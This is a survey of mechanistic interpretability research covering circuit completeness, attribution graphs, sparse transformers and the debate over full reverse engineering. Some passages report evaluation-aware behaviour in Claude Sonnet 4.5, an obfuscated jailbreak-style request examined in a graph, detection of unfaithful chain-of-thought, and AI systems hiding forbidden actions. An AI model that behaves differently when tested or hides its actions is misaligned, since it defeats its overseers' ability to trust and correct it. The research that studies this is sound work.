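The full model counts as minimal because removing either constant breaks the task, even though removing both does no harm. The circuit of A and +1 counts as incomplete, and the way to make it complete is to remove a component. These results also depend on how finely we divide the model, since the full model is no longer minimal if we treat the two constants as one component. Niels and Iván see this as a strong reason to test removing groups of components as well as single ones.

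Their example relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, would have no effect on a component whose output is the same on every prompt, because the mean would equal that output. But the problem would still arise with two components whose outputs vary between prompts and always cancel, such as a head that writes something to the residual stream and a later head that erases it.

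### When either of two components is enough

Redundancy also affects the search for a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways two components, A and B, can combine, called gates, using a one-layer toy transformer built for each. In the table, x is the sum of A's and B's outputs, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A and B each output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where B outputs 1.5.

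| Gate | Formula | Both active | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the OR gate, removing either A or B alone leaves the output at 1. A search that removes one component at a time from the intact model therefore gives both a score of zero, although together they produce the whole output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) also misses both, because the formula is flat when x is 2, so the gradient is zero. ACDC does a little better because its removals are permanent. After it removes A, which has no effect, removing B would change the output, so it keeps B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead.

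Wang and colleagues' formulas classify this example correctly. The circuit containing only A is faithful but incomplete, because removing A (setting K to A) lowers the circuit's output to 0 while the model's stays at 1. The circuit containing both A and B is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is removed, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Denoising finds what noising misses. As Heimersheim and Nanda's two small circuits showed, it detects both components of an OR gate, while noising detects both components of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run each search in both directions, keep the same number of edges from each, and sort the edges by where they appear:

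- Noising only: AND
- Denoising only: OR
- Both: ADDER

To get a single circuit, they combine the two measurements. In ACDC, they add the effects of the two patches and compare the sum with the threshold. In EAP, they add the gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect object, greater-than and agreement tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit leaves fewer backup routes. The difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only circuits with ACDC and clearly more faithful with EAP. They also varied less between runs. For 1,000-edge ACDC circuits on the indirect object task, searching in both directions reduced the average difference between two random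 seeds by about 22 edges.

The gates also fit what researchers already knew about the indirect object circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads from the same group, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads from different groups, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. The search had no information about these groups, so the match is good evidence for the method.

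The label on any single edge is less reliable. An edge that barely makes the noising list and barely misses the denoising list is labeled AND, even if it only adds to the output. The mix of gates also depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, while EAP found far fewer OR edges.

Testing single edges in both directions can still miss parts of a circuit. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both active, or if C and D are both active. In the clean run, removing any one of the four changes nothing, because the other pair is intact. In the corrupted run, restoring any one changes nothing, because its partner is still missing. Only changing two components at once reveals the structure. Chen and colleagues limit their analysis to gates that feed the output directly, so it doesn't cover nested cases like this one.

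### Steps without a cause

A complete trace must give a cause for each step and follow it back to the input tokens. Error nodes prevent this in attribution graphs, because any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the computation that their method misses "dark matter".

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for an office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitals to disguise the request. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt is unlike typical text and a transcoder is likely to do badly on it. Graphs may therefore be least complete for attempts to get around a model's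 safeguards, which people have particular reason to trace.

A graph can have high replacement and completeness scores even when its most important gap is in the error nodes. The scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from errors, but a small share can still be decisive. Suppose a feature activates when its input reaches 3.0, and known features supply 2.8 while an error node supplies 0.4. The error node provides only 12.5% of the input, but without it the feature would be inactive and everything that depends on the feature would change.

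A feature may not represent what people think it represents, which Ameisen and colleagues consider another major source of error. The labels they give features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active and how strongly. A label such as "Texas" might explain why a feature is active on one prompt but not why it is twice as active on another.

### Features that stayed inactive

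A prediction can also depend on features that are inactive, such as the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attribution graphs show only active features by default. An analyst who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but the replacement model has tens of millions of features, and nearly all of them are inactive on any one prompt.

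Paired prompts, such as those about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", narrow the search to features that are active on at least one prompt in the pair. With made-up numbers for a "can't answer" feature that becomes active at 1.0, the comparison might look like this:

| | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Input from being asked a question | +4 | +4 |
| Input from features for known names | −5 | 0 |
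| Total | −1 | +4 |
| Active? | No | Yes |

The drawback is that researchers have to guess which contrast matters. A pair of prompts that differ in whether the name is familiar won't reveal a feature that the model suppressed because of something else, such as the question's topic.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another approach that needs no second prompt, in which an analyst ablates active features one at a time and lists the inactive features that become active. In the example, removing the −5 would raise the total to +4 and reveal the "can't answer" feature. But this approach would also have trouble with redundancy. If two features each contributed −5, the total would be −6, and removing either one would raise it only to −1. The paired prompts would still work, as long as neither suppressing feature was active for Batkin.

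### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a trace has no gaps and no surplus parts, a different trace might meet the same standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and others of toy networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. The study found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and more than one acceptable interpretation. This problem is called non-identifiability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes as the impossibility of inferring a unique explanation from the data. If two explanations describe different algorithms and both pass every test, the tests give us no reason to prefer either.

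One reply is that better experiments can rule out some of the candidate circuits. The blog series *Which Circuit is it?* tries this on a tiny network with four hidden neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several parts of the network, or subcircuits, give the right answer for all four possible inputs. Two of the best, subcircuits 34 and 44, stayed tied even when the inputs were noisy or far outside the normal range.

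The third entry, *poking and editing the circuits*, covers interventions on single neurons. Within the normal range of activations, subcircuit 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better than subcircuit 44. Extreme values inside the subcircuits revealed little, probably because the neurons' outputs level off. Extreme values outside them disrupted the behaviour in both cases, so neither subcircuit is fully isolated from the rest of the network.

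The fourth entry, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patches whole subcircuits in both directions. Several subcircuits scored perfectly as both sufficient and necessary for the answer. Subcircuit 34 beat the others only on two tests of the rest of the network, which measure whether the rest can produce the answer alone and whether corrupting the rest spoils the answer. But "34" specifies only which neurons to keep, and several ways of connecting them got identical scores. The experiments settled which neurons belong in the circuit but not which connections do. Language models will be much harder to trace because nobody can list all their subcircuits.

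Another reply is that several valid accounts can coexist. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" when "A B C D" is followed later by "A B C". They varied how common the tokens were but kept the task the same. The circuits' edges differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated runs with tokens of similar frequency.

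These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same tests did detect a difference in those models, which makes it less likely that the tests were too weak to find one in the other models.

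*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much deeper disagreement on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search settings, including the metric, the type of ablation and the circuit size, using only options from published software and research. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. Agreement in the circuits' behaviour was also little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The most common summary attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to the late layers.

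Circuit size explains part of this. Even if a circuit of 200 edges contains all of a circuit of 10, the two share only 5% of their combined edges. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they contain some information about the model.

Both results can be correct. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same search method, while Mahale also changed the definition of a good circuit. Whether two accounts are compatible depends on how they differ. If the model has two routes to the answer, as in an OR gate, an account of one route is only half complete. If two circuits perform the same computation through slightly different edges, either may be good enough. But if the early layers do most of the computation in one account and the late layers do in another,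 at least one account is wrong or incomplete.

Researchers can also overcount alternatives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starts from a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and chose 12 neurons for each question. To change the answer, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

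The full set of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. Four were enough for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Among questions where the full set worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference on 3 out of 10 in Qwen, 7 out of 10 in Llama and 7 out of 8 in Gemma.

These subsets may be interchangeable parts of one mechanism rather than rival explanations. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, and the preference switched once their total exceeded the original logit difference. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the difference by 0.6. If the difference starts at 2, any four neurons are enough, so the 12 can be divided into three separate sets that each switch the preference. If it starts at 4, seven are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets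 existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one.

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual tests but would be easy to mislabel. On multiple-choice questions about capitals, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons to answer confidently, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

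### Whether anyone can find it

A complete trace is useful only if someone can find and check it. The indirect object circuit has 26 heads, so the completeness formula covers about 67 million possible sets K. Testing them all at one second each would take about two years, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could avoid such exhaustive searches. They proved results for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up the MLP layers of a transformer, and treated each neuron as a component. These are some of the problems they analysed:

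| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Find one that does so on every possible input | Harder still |
| Check whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | Hard in general, but manageable if the set is small |
| Find a circuit that gives the network's output on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Easy |

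"Hard" has a technical meaning here. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists, and no fast method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers.

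The last problem in the table is easy because it requires much less. An analyst can start with the whole network, which gives the right output by definition, and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit just before that last removal quasi-minimal. It still gives the right output and needs the last neuron removed, but it may contain many others that it doesn't need. Finding it takes at most one run per neuron.

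They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find minimal ones. That would explain why it often gives interesting results, and why its circuits can contain surplus parts and change with the settings. The gap between one input and all inputs may also explain why a circuit can match the model on a test set but fail elsewhere.

Tracing language models may still be feasible despite these results. A worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some networks, but trained language models may not be among them. Training could produce structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. An analyst may also not need the smallest circuit, since a trace with a few unnecessary neurons can still be correct. And some of the hard problems, including the first in the table, can be translated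 into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often handles well.

Once a search has narrowed the candidates to a dozen components, an analyst can test every combination by brute force, as Yavuz did. The result is certain for those components on the prompts tested, but it doesn't cover any components the search discarded.

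## How close existing traces come to complete

Elhage and colleagues' account of the one-layer attention-only transformer is the closest thing to a complete trace of a language model. It expresses each logit as a sum. With 12 heads and a text of 100 tokens, the sum has 1,201 terms, one for the direct path and one for each pair of head and token. The account has no error nodes and also covers where each head attends.

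Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether they "fully understand" such a model depends on what the phrase means. For one prompt, an analyst could rank the 1,201 terms and read the largest. Summarising what the model does on every prompt is much harder, because each head's OV table has billions of entries.

Adding an MLP makes even the single prompt harder. Turner, Wu and Batson needed a transcoder and an error term for their one-layer model.

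### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025, published at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to trace. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero.

The researchers started with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The optimiser still calculated gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its updates made it large enough.

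A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few residual-stream dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Training discourages spreading one concept over many channels or neurons because that would use up scarce connections.

To measure whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes in these circuits are very fine-grained. Each is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

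The search gives each node i a learned number τ_i and replaces the node's activation x_i like this:

x_i → s(τ_i) x_i + (1 − s(τ_i)) × (average of x_i over the training data)

The function s is 1 if τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise, so a node either keeps its activation or has it replaced by its average. The algorithm adjusts the τ values to reduce both the task loss and the circuit size. Since s is flat almost everywhere, its true gradient is almost always zero and can't guide these adjustments, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15. If this is the standard cross-entropy loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

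At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted its training data about equally well. Part of this gap may come from how circuit size is counted. The search removes nodes but not individual edges, and a dense model connects almost every pair of nodes that can be connected, so the count includes many weights that may hardly matter. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly.

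### Closing a string, neuron by neuron

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Suppose the text opens a string with the token `("` or `('`:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token and write two signals to the residual stream. The "quote detector" is positive for both tokens. The "quote type classifier" is positive for the double quote and negative for the single one.
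2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The same head uses the quote type as its value and copies it to the last token, where its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

This trace explains why the head attended to the opening quote, which an attribution graph can't do, and it uses only the model's own components.

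Gao and colleagues found that mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit is also necessary. These tests cover two cases of Wang and colleagues' completeness formula, the first where the removed set K is empty and the second where K is the whole circuit. A circuit with 12 nodes has only 4,094 other possible choices of K, so someone could test them all.

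The researchers interpreted two more circuits by hand. One determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a head in layer 4 predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. If the signal is 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after 10 tokens a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict "]". An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model wrongly predict "]]" for a flat list.

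Gao and colleagues confirmed both mistakes, the first in the unpruned model. This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because only someone who knew that the model takes an average would expect a long list to confuse it.

Even here, the explanation covers only part of what the pruning found. The description of the bracket circuit leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The components that it does describe also have many connections that serve other purposes:

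| Task | Components explained | Their connections to the rest of the model | How far the researchers trust the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
| Closing a list | 6 | 283 | Reasonably confident |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | They consider the circuit only partly interpretable |

The number of connections matters because Gao and colleagues eventually want to read circuits directly from the weights, with no task in mind. They are optimistic about this for the string circuit but expect it to be difficult for the other two. They chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

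### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser without making it bigger also lowers its ability. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that such models will probably never match the most capable ones.

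They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model before every attention and MLP stage. For part of the training, they ran some layers from one model and the rest from the other, and trained the combination to match the dense model's predictions.

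In the first test, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its single-quote value and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability for a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

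Both results show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that affects the right answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer in the same steps as the sparse model. To test that, the researchers would have to change an earlier step in the dense model and check whether the later steps respond as they do in the sparse one. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

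### How much of Claude 3.5 Haiku the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on a quarter of their prompts, which is the best available figure for a production model, though they say it is hard to quantify. This doesn't mean that they explained a quarter of the model's computation, and they write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

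Each published diagram also leaves out most of its graph. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the researchers then select and group some of these by hand. Lindsey and colleagues call the results "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The loss from this manual step has not been measured because nobody scored the diagrams. Completeness is therefore hardest to judge for the best-known diagrams of circuits in a production model.

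Gaps in the graphs also make negative results ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned with something the transcoder failed to capture. A complete trace would distinguish these explanations.

### Answers that run to thousands of tokens

Each of these traces ends at a single logit, but many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If one graph takes a minute to compute, graphing every token in a 5,000-token answer would take about three and a half days, and someone would also have to connect the graphs.

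The methods of Walker and Ewetz and of Yuan and colleagues make such connections between tokens, but without identifying the components involved. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use attribution graphs instead. Their aim is to detect unfaithful reasoning, which is reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. It can be correct and still be unfaithful. Their method, CIE-Scorer, saves time by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence:

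1. Discard the tokens where the model was most certain about what to write.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative and let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. Measure how much this changes the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions. A weighted average of the two is the token's necessity, N.
3. Rescale N and the model's uncertainty at that token, H, to run from 0 to 1. Then rank the tokens by importance, where β is a constant that the researchers choose:

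importance = N × (1 + βH)

4. Keep the top few tokens, and build an attribution graph that ends at the last of them and includes features only at the tokens kept.

With β = 1, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has an importance of 1.2, while one with a necessity of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 1 has an importance of 0.6. Uncertainty can raise a token's rank, but a token that makes no difference to the reasoning always has an importance of zero.

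A neural network then compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. The method represents the written reasoning by averaging the model's activations over each sentence at one middle layer. It then links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of vector, and measures the distance between the graphs. A large distance suggests the written reasoning is unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench. They report that it detected unfaithful reasoning better than the existing methods they compared it with, and with less computation than building full circuits. This suggests that attribution graphs covering only a few tokens still contain useful information about long answers.

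CIE-Scorer is a detector and doesn't trace the whole answer. Its final score is a single number, so it can't identify which step of the written reasoning differs from the computation. Both sides of the comparison also come from the model's activations, although one is supposed to represent the text. Each graph contains features only at selected tokens in one sentence, so it can't show a direct path from the question. That path would be the most important part of the explanation if a model took its answer from a hint in the question and never mentioned the hint.

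### The dispute over full understanding

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described their goal as reverse engineering how models work on the inside. Since then, two leading teams have moved away from this goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that progress towards complete reverse engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. They give several reasons to think the goal is still far off:

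- Learned features leave a significant approximation error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves when researchers remove a part, so experiments don't give clean results.
- Behaviour increasingly depends on sampled text, long conversations and the use of tools, as well as on the computation behind each token.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

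They also think that partial understanding is often enough. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The researchers had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on, did no better.

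Nanda and colleagues now choose a measurable task related to the safety of future AI, start with the simplest method that might work, and judge progress by the results. They call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and argue that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, though they don't say it is useless or should stop. They also want to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks rather than by its approximation error.

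Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. These reasons concern the urgency of other work and would apply even if full understanding were achievable, unlike the obstacles the DeepMind team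 listed.

Some critics think the new approach will slow down science. One argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

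*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability methods have extra overhead, and that if researchers judge them against simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it increases understanding. It adds that methods which describe a model's activations in words can produce false reports of the very thoughts that people want to monitor. The DeepMind post partly anticipates the first objection, because it accepts tasks that measure understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

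Gao and colleagues make the most concrete case for continuing. They accept that their method can't fully explain the most capable models, and propose two goals that need less compute. The first is a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could reveal patterns that also occur in larger ones. So far, they have only slight evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, mostly that the same tokens are easy or hard for both. The second goal is a sparse model that explains a dense one only on a narrow range of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal. They also admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Cammarata is more hopeful, because he believes that most neurons are already understandable.

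The Sonnet 4.5 example supports the DeepMind team's claim that researchers can fix a problem without a complete trace. But Nanda and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that such a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of a test and not from a side effect of the intervention. To find out, researchers would need to trace the route from recognising the test to choosing an action, and check that steering changed the behaviour through that route. They can't yet do this reliably with existing traces when the choice develops over a long answer.
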